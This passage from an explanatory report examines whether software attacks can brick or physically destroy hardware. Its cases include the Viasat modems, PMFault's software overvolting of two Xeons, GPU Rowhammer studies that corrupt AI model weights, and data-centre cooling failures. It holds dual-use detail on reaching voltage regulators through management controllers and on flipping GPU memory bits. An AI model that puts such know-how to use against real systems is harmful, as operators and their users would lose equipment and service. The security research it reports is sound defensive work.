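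| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | Zero Day gives no figure | RTUs in the regional grid | Firmware | Staff switched the power back on by hand; unclear for the RTUs |
| BrickerBot, 2017 | Over ten million, by its author's unconfirmed claim | Many makes of poorly secured internet-connected device | Stored data and settings | Reinstall the firmware or replace the device |
| Viasat modems, 2022 | At least 27,000 | Home modems on one satellite service | Data in flash memory | Remote updates for some; nearly 30,000 new modems |
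| US home routers, 2023 | About 600,000 | Three models at one internet provider | Probably firmware | Replacement |

A student in Taiwan wrote CIH, which spread from program to program on Windows computers and then, on a set date, overwrote part of the hard drive. It also tried to overwrite the firmware chip, but this worked only on motherboards that allowed it. Many victims lost their data but had computers that could still start. Estimates of the damage rarely separate these victims from those who needed a new chip.

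In Ukraine, bricking was one part of a larger attack. The attackers opened breakers to cut off the electricity and then, according to Zero Day, overwrote the firmware of RTUs so that operators couldn't close the breakers remotely. They also wiped the operators' computers. Bricking the RTUs prolonged the blackout but didn't cause it. The attackers in Poland attacked the controllers without causing a blackout first.

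BrickerBot attacked internet-connected devices, such as cameras and routers, that still had factory-set passwords. Its anonymous author claimed to be taking them offline before criminals could hijack them. He also claimed to have bricked ten million devices, but nobody has verified that number.

The Viasat case is the best documented of the five. In February 2022, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine began, attackers got into the network that controls the KA-SAT satellite internet service. They sent legitimate management commands to many home modems at the same time. Tens of thousands of modems dropped off the network, most of them within about 45 minutes. Viasat needed 36 hours to establish that something had overwritten the modems' flash memory, according to the summary of *Defending KA-SAT*, its talk at the hacker conference DEF CON.

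Viasat checked the modems and found no physical damage, including to their electrical components, according to its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). It reported that a factory reset would fully restore them. Viasat fixed some modems with over-the-air updates and replaced others because it considered this "the most efficient way to restore service". It shipped nearly 30,000 new modems within five weeks.

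An outside examination broadly supports Viasat's account, which matters because the company had an obvious interest in making the damage sound mild. Hackaday's *The Great Euro Sat Hack Should Be A Warning To Us All* (2022) reports that the security researcher Ruben Santamarta compared the memory of an affected modem with that of a clean one and found heavily corrupted data. Some affected modems did not even show a status light. A household can't do much with a modem in that state, so the reset Viasat described would presumably have to be done in a workshop.

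The modems were cheap, but some of the equipment that depended on them was expensive. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary from NATO's cyber defence research centre in Estonia (CCDCOE), reports that 5,800 German wind turbines were offline for several weeks. It also gives the EU cybersecurity agency's count of at least 27,000 affected devices.

Much less is known about the American routers. Between 25 and 27 October 2023, customers of one internet provider in the Midwest found that their routers had stopped working. Security Boulevard's *‘Pumpkin Eclipse’* (2024) names the provider as Windstream and lists three affected models, two made by ActionTec and one by Sagemcom. Researchers at the telecoms company Lumen later used internet scans to show that the number of these models visible at the provider had fallen by 49 per cent. At least 179,000 ActionTec and more than 480,000 Sagemcom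 routers had disappeared, according to Ars Technica's *Mystery malware destroys 600,000 routers from a single ISP during 72-hour span* (2024). Lumen settled on 600,000 as a cautious estimate because routers regularly join and leave a network.

IT Brew's *Lumen reports rare tailor-made router compromise and the security you can control* (2024) repeats Lumen's description of many of the routers as "permanently inoperable". But a scan can show only that a router has disappeared from the network. Windstream told customers to exchange their routers for new ones because, the customers said, "a remote fix did not seem possible". That is weak evidence of physical damage, since a provider would also replace any router it couldn't reach over the network. Security Boulevard asks whether the routers were really "destroyed" and prefers another outlet's word, "bricked".

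About half of the provider's routers of those three models stayed online. It is hard to say what protected them, because Lumen never found out for certain how the attackers got in.

### A server bricked from a distance

The table includes no servers, which are the devices that matter for GPUs. The closest published demonstration comes from Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security. In 2018, its researchers assumed that an attacker already had some access to a server, through malware or a stolen password. They corrupted the management controller's firmware and used the controller to erase the firmware that starts the host processors. The server was unusable after it restarted.

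Because the management controller no longer worked either, nobody could repair the machine remotely. John Loucaides of Eclypsium told Dark Reading, for its article *How to Remotely Brick a Server*, that an owner would have to open every affected server and connect to it physically to load new firmware. He added that most IT staff don't know how to do this.

Eclypsium's *Remotely Bricking a Server* warns that attackers could "permanently brick the hardware across entire data centers". The word "permanently" doesn't fit with what Loucaides said about recovery. The demonstration also used a server that the researchers could access from the start, so it doesn't show that an attacker could do the same to a whole data centre. It does show that an attack can disable the remote repair that operators count on. Some newer servers can restore their firmware from a protected copy, which would make this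 kind of attack less effective.

### Many identical devices, and cheap ones

The largest confirmed counts in the table came from cases where one operator ran many nearly identical devices. At Viasat, one management network could send commands to every modem the attackers wanted to reach. The American routers belonged to one provider and came in only three models. In Poland, by contrast, the attackers needed a separate method for each make of device and reached about 30 sites.

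Even hitting those 30 depended on similarities between sites. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* lists standardised configurations among the reasons an attack on one small power site can be repeated at others. The firm told Zero Day's readers that where many sites have the same firewall with the same weakness, "a single exploit becomes a system-wide compromise".

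BrickerBot would be the exception if its author's claim were true, since ten million devices from many manufacturers would include more than a few models and belong to more than one operator. Even then, the devices would all have had a factory-set password and been reachable by anyone on the internet. CIH also spread across computers from many manufacturers, but it could brick only those whose motherboards left the firmware chip unprotected. An attack can therefore brick many different models, but only machines that share the weakness it exploits.

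Whether a bricked device was repaired or replaced depended mostly on cost. To repair a router, the provider has to collect it, pay a technician to open it and rewrite the chip, test it and send it back. If the technician's work takes half an hour per router, repairing 600,000 routers takes 300,000 hours, or about 150 people working full time for a year, and the customers have no internet while they wait. Posting a new router costs less and gets the customer online sooner, so nobody pays to repair the old one, even though it could be repaired.

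Unlike a router, a server with eight GPUs would be worth repairing. Even several hours of a specialist's time would cost a small fraction of the server's price, and the owner could not count on getting another one quickly. The owner might still replace a cheap part, such as the management controller's module, but would not scrap the GPUs over corrupt firmware elsewhere in the server.

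## Can software physically destroy a server processor?

Researchers have deliberately destroyed at least two server processors with software, both in a laboratory. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) describes using only software to supply two Intel Xeons, one after the other, with nearly twice their maximum rated voltage. Good firmware can revive a bricked controller, but it could not repair these processors. The method worked on one model of motherboard. On another manufacturer's board the researchers could only cut the power, and a newer board from the first manufacturer blocked the attack completely.

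### How a chip fails

A processor contains a billion or more transistors, microscopic switches that turn currents on and off. Each has a control electrode, the gate, and a layer of insulation about two nanometres thick (roughly ten atoms) separates the gate from the current it controls. The gate acts through its electric field, which is why the layer has to be so thin. The strength of the field is

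E = V/d

where V is the voltage across the layer and d is its thickness. One volt across two nanometres makes a field of 500 million volts per metre. Air gives way to a spark at about three million. The insulation in a chip is far stronger than air, but it too breaks down somewhere around a billion volts per metre. In round figures, then, a chip spends its working life at about half the field that would ruin it, which is close to the margin the rotors had at Natanz.

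When the layer breaks down, current rushes through it, heats the spot and leaves a conducting path. The transistor then leaks permanently, and a single leaking transistor in a critical circuit can stop the whole processor.

A lower voltage can also break the layer if it is applied for long enough, because small defects build up in the insulation until they form a path across it. Engineers often model the time this takes as proportional to 1/Vⁿ, where V is the voltage and n can be around 40 for very thin layers. With that value, ten per cent more voltage shortens the layer's life about 45-fold. Manufacturers leave some margin, but a modest rise in voltage uses it up quickly.

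Heat usually damages a chip more slowly. The power a chip uses for switching grows with the square of the voltage, so a chip run at too high a voltage also runs hot. The silicon, the solder and the circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, and the strain can crack the joints between them. The silicon itself will not melt, since that takes about 1,400 °C.

Moderate overstress ages a chip over months or years. Electric charge gets stuck in the insulation and makes the transistors switch more slowly, while the current pushes metal atoms along the finest wires and thins them in places. Both processes occur in every working chip, but high voltage and heat speed them up. An aged chip needs more voltage to run at the same speed. Without it, the chip produces errors, and programs crash for no apparent reason.

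### Why most processors slow down or switch off first

A program can't normally burn out a processor just by giving it hard work. Sensors on the chip measure its temperature, and at around 100 °C the processor lowers its speed and voltage. If it keeps getting hotter, a separate circuit cuts the power, and on most processors this doesn't depend on the operating system. The voltage regulator usually has its own current and temperature limits. A server whose fans fail will therefore most likely slow down and then switch off, and it will start again once someone has fixed the fans.

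These protections work because heat takes time to build up. They are much less effective against a sudden jump in voltage, which can break the insulation before the chip warms enough for any sensor to react. The regulator is the place to stop such a jump. On a typical board it takes in about 12 volts, so the energy needed to destroy the processor is always present a few centimetres away.

The processor normally sends the voltage regulator a signal specifying the voltage it needs. On many server boards, the regulator also accepts commands over a second connection, which lets operators monitor and fine-tune the power supply. If the regulator has no fixed maximum voltage, anyone who gains control of that connection can set the processor's voltage.

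### The PMFault experiment

Chen and Oswald, of the University of Birmingham, used a Xeon rated for 0.55 to 1.52 volts on a common Supermicro X11 motherboard. They assumed the attacker already had administrator rights on the server's operating system. Ransomware sometimes obtains these rights, and a customer who rents a whole machine from a cloud provider starts with them. The attacker needed neither physical access nor the management controller's password.

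The board's weakness was that its management controller accepted requests from the operating system without a password and was connected to the voltage regulator. Software could therefore make the regulator supply far more voltage than the processor could withstand. Software could also change the regulator's safeguard against excessive current.

The researchers raised the processor's supply voltage to about 2.84 volts, 87 per cent above its maximum, for about a millisecond at a time. Within a few seconds the processor was dead and the server would not start. They repeated this on a second, identical processor and then stopped for "environmental and financial reasons".

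The researchers call the result "bricking", but the server would have needed a new processor to work again. They don't report examining the dead chips to find out which part failed. A millisecond is probably too short to heat a whole processor much, so the cause is more likely broken insulation, perhaps followed by intense heat at the spot where it broke.

Two chips are a small sample. A method that worked only a quarter of the time would still succeed on both chips about one time in 16. The physics suggests that the true rate is a good deal higher, but nobody has published a larger test. The researchers could repeat the same paper's other main experiment many more times because it left the chip intact. It lowered the voltage instead, which makes a processor miscalculate and can expose secret keys. They automated this experiment and ran it 253 times in about nine hours.

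Chen and Oswald needed physical access to a board to develop the attack, though not to carry it out. They soldered wires to the board and watched its signals on an oscilloscope. The regulator's documentation wasn't public, so they worked from the data sheet of a similar model by the same manufacturer. They point out that all boards of one model have the same components and connections, so what they learned from theirs applies to the others.

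### What happened on other boards

Chen and Oswald tried to find out how far the problem extended, though they had access to few servers.

| Board | What the researchers managed to do | What would restore the server |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro X11, the main test board | Destroyed two processors | A new processor |
| Two more Supermicro X11 models | Lowered the voltage until the system crashed; did not try to raise it | A restart |
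| ASRock server board | Switched off the processor's power | Someone cutting the power by hand |
| Supermicro X12 | Nothing; the board blocked the attack | No repair needed |

The ASRock board had a regulator from a different manufacturer, and the commands that had worked on the Supermicro board did not work on it. The researchers lacked the documentation to set its voltage precisely, but they found a way to make it stop supplying the processor, which crashed the server. Trying to restart the server remotely would only have put it into an endless loop of restarts. The server was disabled but not bricked, because someone could still recover it by going to the machine and disconnecting the power.

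This result could mean that the ASRock board is safe from overvoltage, or only that the researchers did not know enough about its regulator. They lean towards the second explanation and think that someone who knew the right commands might be able to destroy the processor. In either case, an attacker who can destroy processors on one board would have to start the research again for a board with a different regulator.

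The researchers did not test whether they could burn out the two additional X11 boards, because a third party had lent them the boards for remote testing. They believe both are as vulnerable as the first, which is a reasonable guess since they could lower the voltage on these boards.

The X12 server, which Supermicro supplied, had three defences that the older boards lacked. Its management controller checked the digital signature on new firmware and filtered out commands meant for the regulator, and its processor had no direct connection to the regulator's control link. Supermicro had designed these defences before it heard from the researchers. Chen and Oswald concluded that the board was not directly vulnerable, but warned that undiscovered flaws might remain in the management controller's software. Intel checked its own server boards and told the researchers that it had found none that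 were vulnerable.

Supermicro's public notice, *Voltage Regulator Module (VRM) and Inter-Integrated Circuit (I²C) Overvolting/Undervolting, January 2023* (2023), does not quite match this. It lists the X12 line among the affected products, together with X11 and two lines of boards for AMD processors, H11 and H12, yet Supermicro had told the researchers that the attack did not work on its 12th generation. The notice gives no explanation. Supermicro may have listed whole product lines as a precaution, or some X12 boards may have lacked the defences of the one it lent out. The safest conclusion is that one X12 board resisted the attack, though others may not have done so before they received the update.

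Supermicro rated the flaw as high severity and promised signed firmware for the management controllers of all affected boards. Once an owner installs it, the controller will not go back to unsigned firmware. In its notice, Supermicro referred to voltages outside the specified range that "affect normal computations" but did not mention that the researchers had destroyed two processors.

### Hardwired limits and limits set in software

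Signed firmware makes the regulator harder to reach but leaves it unchanged. Chen and Oswald regard the lack of a hardwired voltage limit as the underlying fault, because a later attack might find another way to send the regulator commands. Their long-term fix is a regulator with such a limit. They also suggest interim measures, such as a small chip that monitors the control link and blocks dangerous commands. On some boards the owner can also disconnect the link with a jumper, a small removable connector, although the manual for the researchers' main test board did not mention the jumper.

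Such a regulator would have stopped PMFault. If the ceiling had been 1.6 volts, the attackers could have exceeded the processor's rating by about five per cent instead of 87. But a software update can't add a hardwired limit to an existing server, so these limits mostly protect servers that manufacturers have yet to build. Older servers have to rely on software to keep intruders away from the controls.

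Manufacturers leave voltage limits to software for several reasons. One regulator may have to serve many kinds of processor, each with its own safe range, and some customers want to run their chips faster than the specification allows. Manufacturers can also correct a firmware limit after the product has gone on sale, as AMD has had to do.

In April 2023, some owners of AMD's Ryzen 7000 desktop processors found that part of the chip had burned and damaged the socket beneath it. Bonshor (2023), in *AMD Issues Second Statement on Ryzen 7000 Burnout Issues*, reports that AMD had apparently traced this to voltages that rose too high when users switched on a faster memory setting. AMD sent motherboard manufacturers new firmware that, according to a company statement quoted by AnandTech, capped one of the chip's supply voltages at 1.3 volts. No attacker was involved, but the settings that shipped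 with ordinary products had been enough to burn a processor, and a small firmware change could prevent it.

AMD was still adding limits of this kind in November 2026. TechPowerUp's *AMD AGESA 1.3.0.1f Patch Arrives to Limit Max vCore* reports a new 1.4-volt limit for some Ryzen 8000 desktop processors. Olšan's *I některé procesory Ryzen ohrožuje problém s vysokým napětím* points out that AMD gave no reason for the change. Its protective purpose is therefore an inference. Olšan adds that some boards may have been exceeding 1.4 volts in short pulses without their owners noticing.

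A cap in firmware protects well against accidents, but against an attacker it is only as strong as the check that stops unauthorised people from replacing the firmware.

### Intel's ageing desktop processors

Even a hardwired ceiling would not protect a chip from smaller excesses that last for months. Intel's 13th and 14th generation Core desktop processors, for example, began to crash and freeze after a period of normal use. In Intel's September 2024 diagnosis, *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, Hannaford traces the fault to a circuit that helps distribute the clock signal, the steady pulse that keeps a processor's parts in step. The circuit aged unusually fast under high voltage and heat, and the timing of the pulse drifted.

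Hannaford lists four causes. Some motherboards delivered more power than Intel recommended. The other three involved microcode, the low-level software inside the processor. One fault let the top models keep running at high speed when they were already hot. Another made the processor request high voltages too often and for too long. The third involved both microcode and the motherboard's firmware, which together requested too much voltage even when the computer was idle or nearly so. Microcode that was supposed to protect the processor was therefore wearing it out during normal use.

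Intel says that repeated episodes of high voltage can gradually raise the minimum voltage a processor needs, which is consistent with how chips normally age. In August 2024 it issued microcode that limits voltage requests above 1.55 volts. The update can stop the excess voltage but can't reverse existing wear. Intel described it as preventive for processors that did not yet show symptoms and told owners of unstable ones to contact customer support. TechSpot calls the damage permanent and notes that Intel extended the warranty.

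Finding all the causes took a long time. Intel followed the August update with another in September, and later released one more because of a few reports about computers that had run for days with little to do. Some of these processors also had a manufacturing defect, oxidation in their internal connections, which caused similar crashes and made diagnosis harder. According to Intel's *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors*, only a small number of the reports involved that defect, and there was no practical way to tell the two problems apart on a computer in use.

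The case is good evidence that code can slowly damage processors in large numbers of homes and offices, but much weaker evidence about what an attacker could do. Not every processor of these generations was affected, and Intel has not said how many failed. The chips already ran close to their limits. Intel says the previous generation was not at risk because it used lower voltages and speeds, and server processors also tend to run more slowly than the fastest desktop models. An attacker who wanted to age chips would have to keep control of them for months and would not know in advance which ones would fail. However, Intel's experience suggests that the owners might take a long time to work out why their computers were crashing.

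Thubron, in *Asrock responds to reports of Ryzen 9000 CPU failures*, gives an estimate of about 350 people whose AMD Ryzen 9000 processors had failed on ASRock and Asus boards by early 2026. An ASRock representative had blamed current limits set too high and promised that a firmware update would fix the problem, but the reports continued. If that explanation is right, this is another case of bad settings destroying chips, but it is weak evidence because neither manufacturer has confirmed a cause.

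### Drives that failed on schedule

In November 2019 a supplier warned HPE, a large server manufacturer, about a firmware defect in certain models of its solid-state drives, which store data on chips instead of spinning disks. The defect would make the drives fail after exactly 32,768 hours of operation, or three years, 270 days and eight hours. Three months later a supplier told HPE about a similar defect that would make other models fail at 40,000 hours.

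The first failures, at 32,768 hours, may have come from a counter of operating hours exceeding its maximum. A common way of storing whole numbers in a computer allows values only up to 32,767. A counter that goes one step past that limit can turn negative and make the program that reads it malfunction. HPE does not confirm this explanation, and it would not account for the failures at 40,000 hours.

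StorageReview's *HPE Announces Critical Firmware Update for Specific SAS SSDs* reports that neither a failed drive nor its data could be recovered, and that drives put into service together were expected to fail at the same time. This is especially bad for servers, because companies often install drives in batches and keep copies of the same data on several of them. If those drives are all the same age and model, every copy can be lost within hours.

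The drives were bricked beyond practical repair, but nothing in HPE's account suggests that any component burned out or broke. The defect shows that a few lines of faulty firmware can go unnoticed for years and then disable many identical devices at nearly the same time. It isn't evidence that an outsider could have put such code there, because the firmware came from the supplier through normal channels. To do the same on purpose, an attacker would have had to get into the supplier's development process or find a way to install altered firmware on the drives.

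HPE's customers also had a warning, which the victims of a deliberate attack would lack. Apart from one product that was already at risk, the drives with the 40,000-hour defect could not start failing until October 2020, eight months after HPE learned of it. HPE published fixed firmware and tools for finding the affected drives, and owners who updated in time kept their drives and data.

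## Has anyone shown the same for a data-centre GPU?

Nobody appears to have published a demonstration of software permanently damaging a data-centre GPU. In the closest deliberate case, Chen and Oswald destroyed two Xeon CPUs. Researchers have corrupted GPU memory several times, and one experiment left a card marked as defective, although no part had burned out. Some consumer graphics cards have failed while running ordinary software, but in the best-known case the manufacturer blamed its own soldering.

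### Why the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence

Nobody seems to have published a failed attempt to destroy a data-centre GPU either, so the lack of a published success is not good evidence that destroying one is hard.

Cost is one likely reason. Chen and Oswald stopped after two processors partly because of the expense, and a GPU costs much more. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre model from 2022, has typically sold for 25,000 dollars or more, and some newer models come eight to a board.

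Many academics rent GPUs instead. A tenant can run programs on a GPU but usually can't touch its board or change its firmware, and no cloud company wants its hardware burned out. These limits also hinder much gentler experiments. For *GPUThor*, a study of memory errors, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) rented three of their four main cards, and the provider would not let them switch on the memory's error correction.

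Researchers also keep findings confidential while a manufacturer works on a response. The same team told NVIDIA on 29 April 2026 what it had found, and NVIDIA asked it to keep the findings confidential until 25 August. A government that knew how to destroy GPUs would have reason to keep that secret for much longer. NVIDIA presumably knows what voltage destroys its chips, but it has little to gain from disclosing it.

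Chen and Oswald imagined ransomware that threatens to damage a processor unless the owner pays, and the same threat would be worth far more against a rack of GPUs. No gang is publicly known to have carried out such an attack. That is some evidence that it isn't easy, although criminals have plenty of simpler ways to make money from a server they have broken into.

### Energy and limits in a GPU

Physical damage at Natanz required enough energy to wreck the machine, software that controlled that energy, and protection that software could defeat or deceive. A GPU has enough energy. NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, most of which goes into about eight square centimetres of silicon. At roughly one volt, that means a current of several hundred amperes.

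The silicon weighs about 1.5 grams, and one joule warms it by about one degree. If all 700 watts stayed in the silicon, it would get nearly 700 degrees hotter in a second. In practice, the heat flows into a metal heat sink. A kilogram of copper needs about 385 joules to warm by one degree. Even with no air moving over it, a copper heat sink of that weight would warm by less than two degrees a second, which gives a temperature sensor plenty of time to react.

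Unlike a centrifuge or a generator, a GPU has no fast-moving mass, so if it loses power it stops and cools down. Cutting the power is therefore a safe response to almost any fault. A GPU also never needs a voltage far above its normal range, so a hardwired limit could block dangerous voltages without affecting normal operation.

Software has some control over a GPU's voltage. *Lightning* (2021) describes NVIDIA cards whose voltage controller takes settings from the driver, the program through which the operating system runs the card. The researchers used software alone to lower the voltage far below normal. They also found that the hardware did not enforce a safe combination of voltage and speed, so a GPU could run fast on too little voltage and make errors. These faults were temporary, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether software could raise the voltage enough to damage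 the card.

That depends on the protection limits, which NVIDIA documents only in part. The manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's tool for monitoring and managing GPUs, distinguishes the limits that software applies from those that hardware applies.

| Quantity | What NVIDIA documents | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Software lowers the speed of a hot GPU; the hardware has its own slowdown threshold, and there is a further one for shutdown | Whether firmware can move the hardware thresholds |
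| Power and current | Administrators can change the power cap, but only within a set range; the hardware can cut the speed by half or more if the GPU draws too much | What could alter the range |
| Voltage | The GPU's voltage changes with its speed | The highest voltage the regulator can deliver, and whether that limit is hardwired |
| Firmware | The GPU checks signatures on important firmware | Exactly which protection settings that firmware controls |

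In the manual, "hardware" means that a circuit slows the GPU down without waiting for the driver. It doesn't necessarily mean that the temperature or power at which the circuit acts is hardwired, because firmware might set that number when the card starts.

The missing information about voltage matters most, because slowing down would not save a chip from bursts of excess voltage as short as PMFault's. Nobody outside the industry can say whether the same could happen on a data-centre board without knowing how its regulator is built.

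The signature checks do seem to keep outsiders away from the controls. NVIDIA began requiring signed firmware for some functions with GPUs it released in 2014, which caused years of trouble for the volunteers who write Nouveau, an open-source driver for its cards. Although they were skilled programmers with full control of their own computers, they could not get several generations of GPU to run above the low speed at which the chips start. However, a valid signature only proves that NVIDIA approved the firmware, so the checks would not stop a harmful setting that NVIDIA had approved by mistake.

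### Graphics cards that died in ordinary use

In July 2021, people testing *New World*, an online game from Amazon, reported that it had broken their graphics cards. Many of the reports involved RTX 3090 cards made by EVGA, a company that built cards around NVIDIA's chips. Some had failed while the game showed a menu. A menu is so easy to draw that a card may draw it hundreds of times a second unless the game sets a cap, and this can make the card work hard. Amazon said the game was safe and used standard Windows graphics functions, but it added a cap to the menus.

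In September of that year, EVGA said it had received about two dozen dead cards. It had X-rayed them and found poor soldering around the transistors that switch the current in the voltage regulator. All of them came from early production in 2020, and EVGA said well under one per cent of the RTX 3090s it had sold were affected. It replaced the dead cards.

EVGA had an interest in presenting the fault as rare, but its explanation fits the fact that most owners of the same card played the game without trouble. An attacker who ran the same workload on every RTX 3090 would have broken only the small number with bad soldering. The case shows that a card's limits protect it only if the board is as sound as its designers assumed.

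NVIDIA's 196.75 driver, from March 2010, comes closer to a cyberweapon because the software itself was at fault. Users reported that their fans no longer sped up as their cards got hotter, and some said their cards had died. NVIDIA withdrew the driver within days, acknowledged the reports about fan speed, and told customers to use the previous version. It did not say how many cards were damaged.

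A GPU that overheats should slow down or shut off, so these permanent failures are a little puzzling. The memory or the voltage regulator may have got too hot before the GPU did. Owners also tend to blame whatever they installed last, so some cards may already have been failing. The accident would be hard to repeat on most data-centre GPUs, which have no fans of their own and depend on the server's fans or liquid cooling.

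### Corrupting a GPU's memory

Most published attacks on GPUs are Rowhammer attacks. Memory stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in closely packed rows. If a program reads one row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak from cells in nearby rows and flip some of their bits. The cells still work, and they hold the correct value again once it is rewritten.

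In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this to the memory of a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. They found only eight bits they could flip in the part of the memory they tested, but flipping one was enough to ruin an AI model.

The reason lies in how computers store the model's weights. The models in the experiment used 16 bits for each weight, in a format that works like scientific notation:

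w = ±2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1,024)

Five of the bits store e, which sets the number's rough size, and ten store m, which sets its exact value within that range. The highest bit of e is worth 16, and in almost any trained model the weights are small enough for this bit to start at 0. Flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which is far larger than anything the model adds to it.

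The researchers tried four of their bit flips on five models that recognise images. Two of the flips could hit the highest bit of e, and they cut one model's accuracy from about 80 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. The other two hit bits of m and made almost no difference. Hitting a weight that mattered depended partly on chance, but on average eight attempts were enough to remove over 99 per cent of a model's accuracy.

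In the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, one of the researchers describes the result as "catastrophic brain damage". That fairly describes what happened to the model, but the card was unharmed, and its owner could load a fresh copy of the weights and carry on. This barely counts as disabling the machine, though unnoticed wrong answers could do more harm than a crash.

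Four studies followed in 2026, all testing the same model of card, among others. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) produced many more errors and used them to read and change the host computer's memory. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, describes a similar attack called GeForge, which also flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took over the host even when the host had enabled its IOMMU, a safeguard that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. *GPUThor* then greatly increased the number of errors.

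| Study | Bit flips per gigabyte on the RTX A6000 | What the researchers used them for |
|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | 16 | Ruining the accuracy of AI models |
| GeForge | 18 | Taking over the host computer |
| *GPUBreach* | 45 | Taking over the host despite the IOMMU |
| *GDDRHammer* | 758 | Taking over the host computer |
| *GPUThor* | 114,488 | Crashing the GPU and taking over the host despite error correction |

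The last row is important because NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the defence. The memory stores a few extra bits with each small block of data, which let it repair one flipped bit and detect two. Error correction can slow AI programs by up to ten per cent, so some cloud companies leave it off. The earlier studies flipped so few bits that two almost never fell in the same block. In *GPUThor*, two fell in the same block about once an hour on an A6000 with error correction on.

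Each of these double errors crashed every program on the GPU, and the card stayed unusable until someone reset it. The researchers estimate that a cloud server under continuous attack would be unavailable about 23 per cent of the time, assuming each recovery takes about 20 minutes. Newer server GPUs can often confine such an error to the program that triggered it.

None of the five studies produced errors on the kind of GPU that trains the largest AI models. Those GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked chips beside the processor. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on the A100, and *GPUThor* found none on the A30, which also has HBM, or on the A10, L4 and L40, three data-centre models with other kinds of memory. The researchers caution that a different pattern of reads might succeed. Other researchers have flipped bits in an older version of HBM using special test equipment, so HBM is not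 immune in principle.

NVIDIA issued new guidance on *GPUThor* in August 2026. OSG (2026), which runs a shared computing network for research, passed the guidance on to its members and noted that Rowhammer affects memory chips in general, not only NVIDIA's products.

### A working card marked as defective

One effect reported in *GPUThor* was permanent. When an A6000 detects an error it can't correct, it treats the row of memory as failing, retires it permanently and uses a spare after the next reset. Each bank, or section of the memory, has eight spares. After a ninth error in the same bank, the GPU has no spares left and flags a failed repair. Under NVIDIA's policy, the card then qualifies for replacement. *GPUThor* reached this point within 18 hours.

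The retired rows were probably as good as any others on the card. Rowhammer had caused the errors, and the GPU could not distinguish an attack from a worn-out part. Lin and colleagues worry mainly about customers who might do this on purpose to get a free replacement. They also report that they stopped the GPU from retiring rows in their experiments by restoring a small store of data on the card before each reset. Row retirement is therefore less permanent than it sounds, at least for someone with full access to the machine.

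An operator following the policy would still send the card back, although nothing in it had physically broken. The attack took most of a day on one card and caused repeated crashes, which an administrator watching the error counts should notice.

### Changes that nobody can reverse

Many chips contain eFuses, which can be burned to make a permanent change. Manufacturers burn some in the factory, for example to record a chip's identity or switch off a faulty section. On some devices, authorised firmware burns more later. Certain updates to Nintendo's Switch console burn a fuse so that the console will not start older versions of its software, which may have known security flaws. NVIDIA makes small computers called Jetson for robots and similar machines, and warns developers in the manual that burning the fuses is irreversible.

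A fuse burned with the wrong value could make a chip reject all firmware, including a good copy. Nearly all of the chip's circuits would still be sound, but a technician could not repair it by rewriting a memory chip, so the owner would have to replace it. Disabling a chip this way would need neither high voltage nor heat.

An attacker would first need firmware that the GPU accepted as genuine, or a flaw in how the GPU checks firmware. Even that might not be enough, because a manufacturer can lock the important fuses before it sells the chip. NVIDIA does not publish which fuses firmware can still burn on its data-centre GPUs, and no one is known to have disabled one of these GPUs by burning its fuses.

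## Could an attack on cooling or power destroy the machines inside a data centre?

GPUs depend on their building for cooling and power, and computers control much of the equipment that provides them. The chillers, pumps and backup generators are industrial machines, and software has broken machines like them before. If an attack stopped this equipment, the servers would most likely switch themselves off undamaged. That protection can fail, as it did in 2018, when heat ruined many storage servers in a Microsoft data centre before they could shut down.

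### How heat gets out and power gets in

In an air-cooled data centre, fans pull cold air through the servers and blow it out hot on the other side. Air conditioners transfer the heat from this air to water, chillers cool the water, and equipment such as cooling towers releases the heat outdoors. In a liquid-cooled server, liquid flows through a metal plate on each chip and carries the heat to the building's water system.

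*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how power usually reaches the servers. It flows from the grid through transformers to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which contains batteries, and then through distribution units to the power supplies in the server cabinets. Large data centres normally have two such paths. If the grid fails, the batteries power the servers for some minutes while generators start.

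A complete loss of power may erase unsaved work but is fairly safe for the hardware. Too much voltage is more dangerous. A surge from the grid has to get through the surge suppressors, the UPS and the server's own power supply before it reaches the voltage regulator beside the GPU. The power supply would probably fail first, and it is one of the easier parts to replace.

Servers are in more danger when the cooling fails and the power stays on. Suppose a room contains 50 cubic metres of air for each B300 server. That air weighs about 60 kilograms and needs about 60 kilojoules to warm by one degree. The server gives off 14.5 kilojoules of heat a second, so the air could warm by nearly 15 degrees a minute if nothing else absorbed the heat. But the walls, the racks and the cold water left in the pipes absorb much of it, which gives the operator longer to respond.

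Sensors in the room and the servers normally raise an alarm first, and the server fans speed up. Operators can then stop jobs or move them to another building. If the air entering a server gets hotter than a set limit, the server shuts itself down or the operator's software does it. The chips' own temperature limits, at around 100 °C, are the last protection.

A liquid-cooled chip heats up faster if the liquid stops flowing. If the plate on a 1,000-watt chip contains 300 grams of copper and 50 grams of water, it will warm by about three degrees a second. That still gives a sensor on the chip several seconds to respond.

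An overheated server may stop only until the cooling returns, which is an outage. It may instead keep working but fail some years early, or need new parts before it can restart. Reports of a data centre "taken down" by heat rarely distinguish between these outcomes.

### The failure at CME's data centre

In November 2025 the cooling failed at CyrusOne's data centre in Aurora, Illinois, but the power stayed on. The building houses the trading systems of CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. The failure is a fair guide to what an attack on cooling might do, although it wasn't caused by one.

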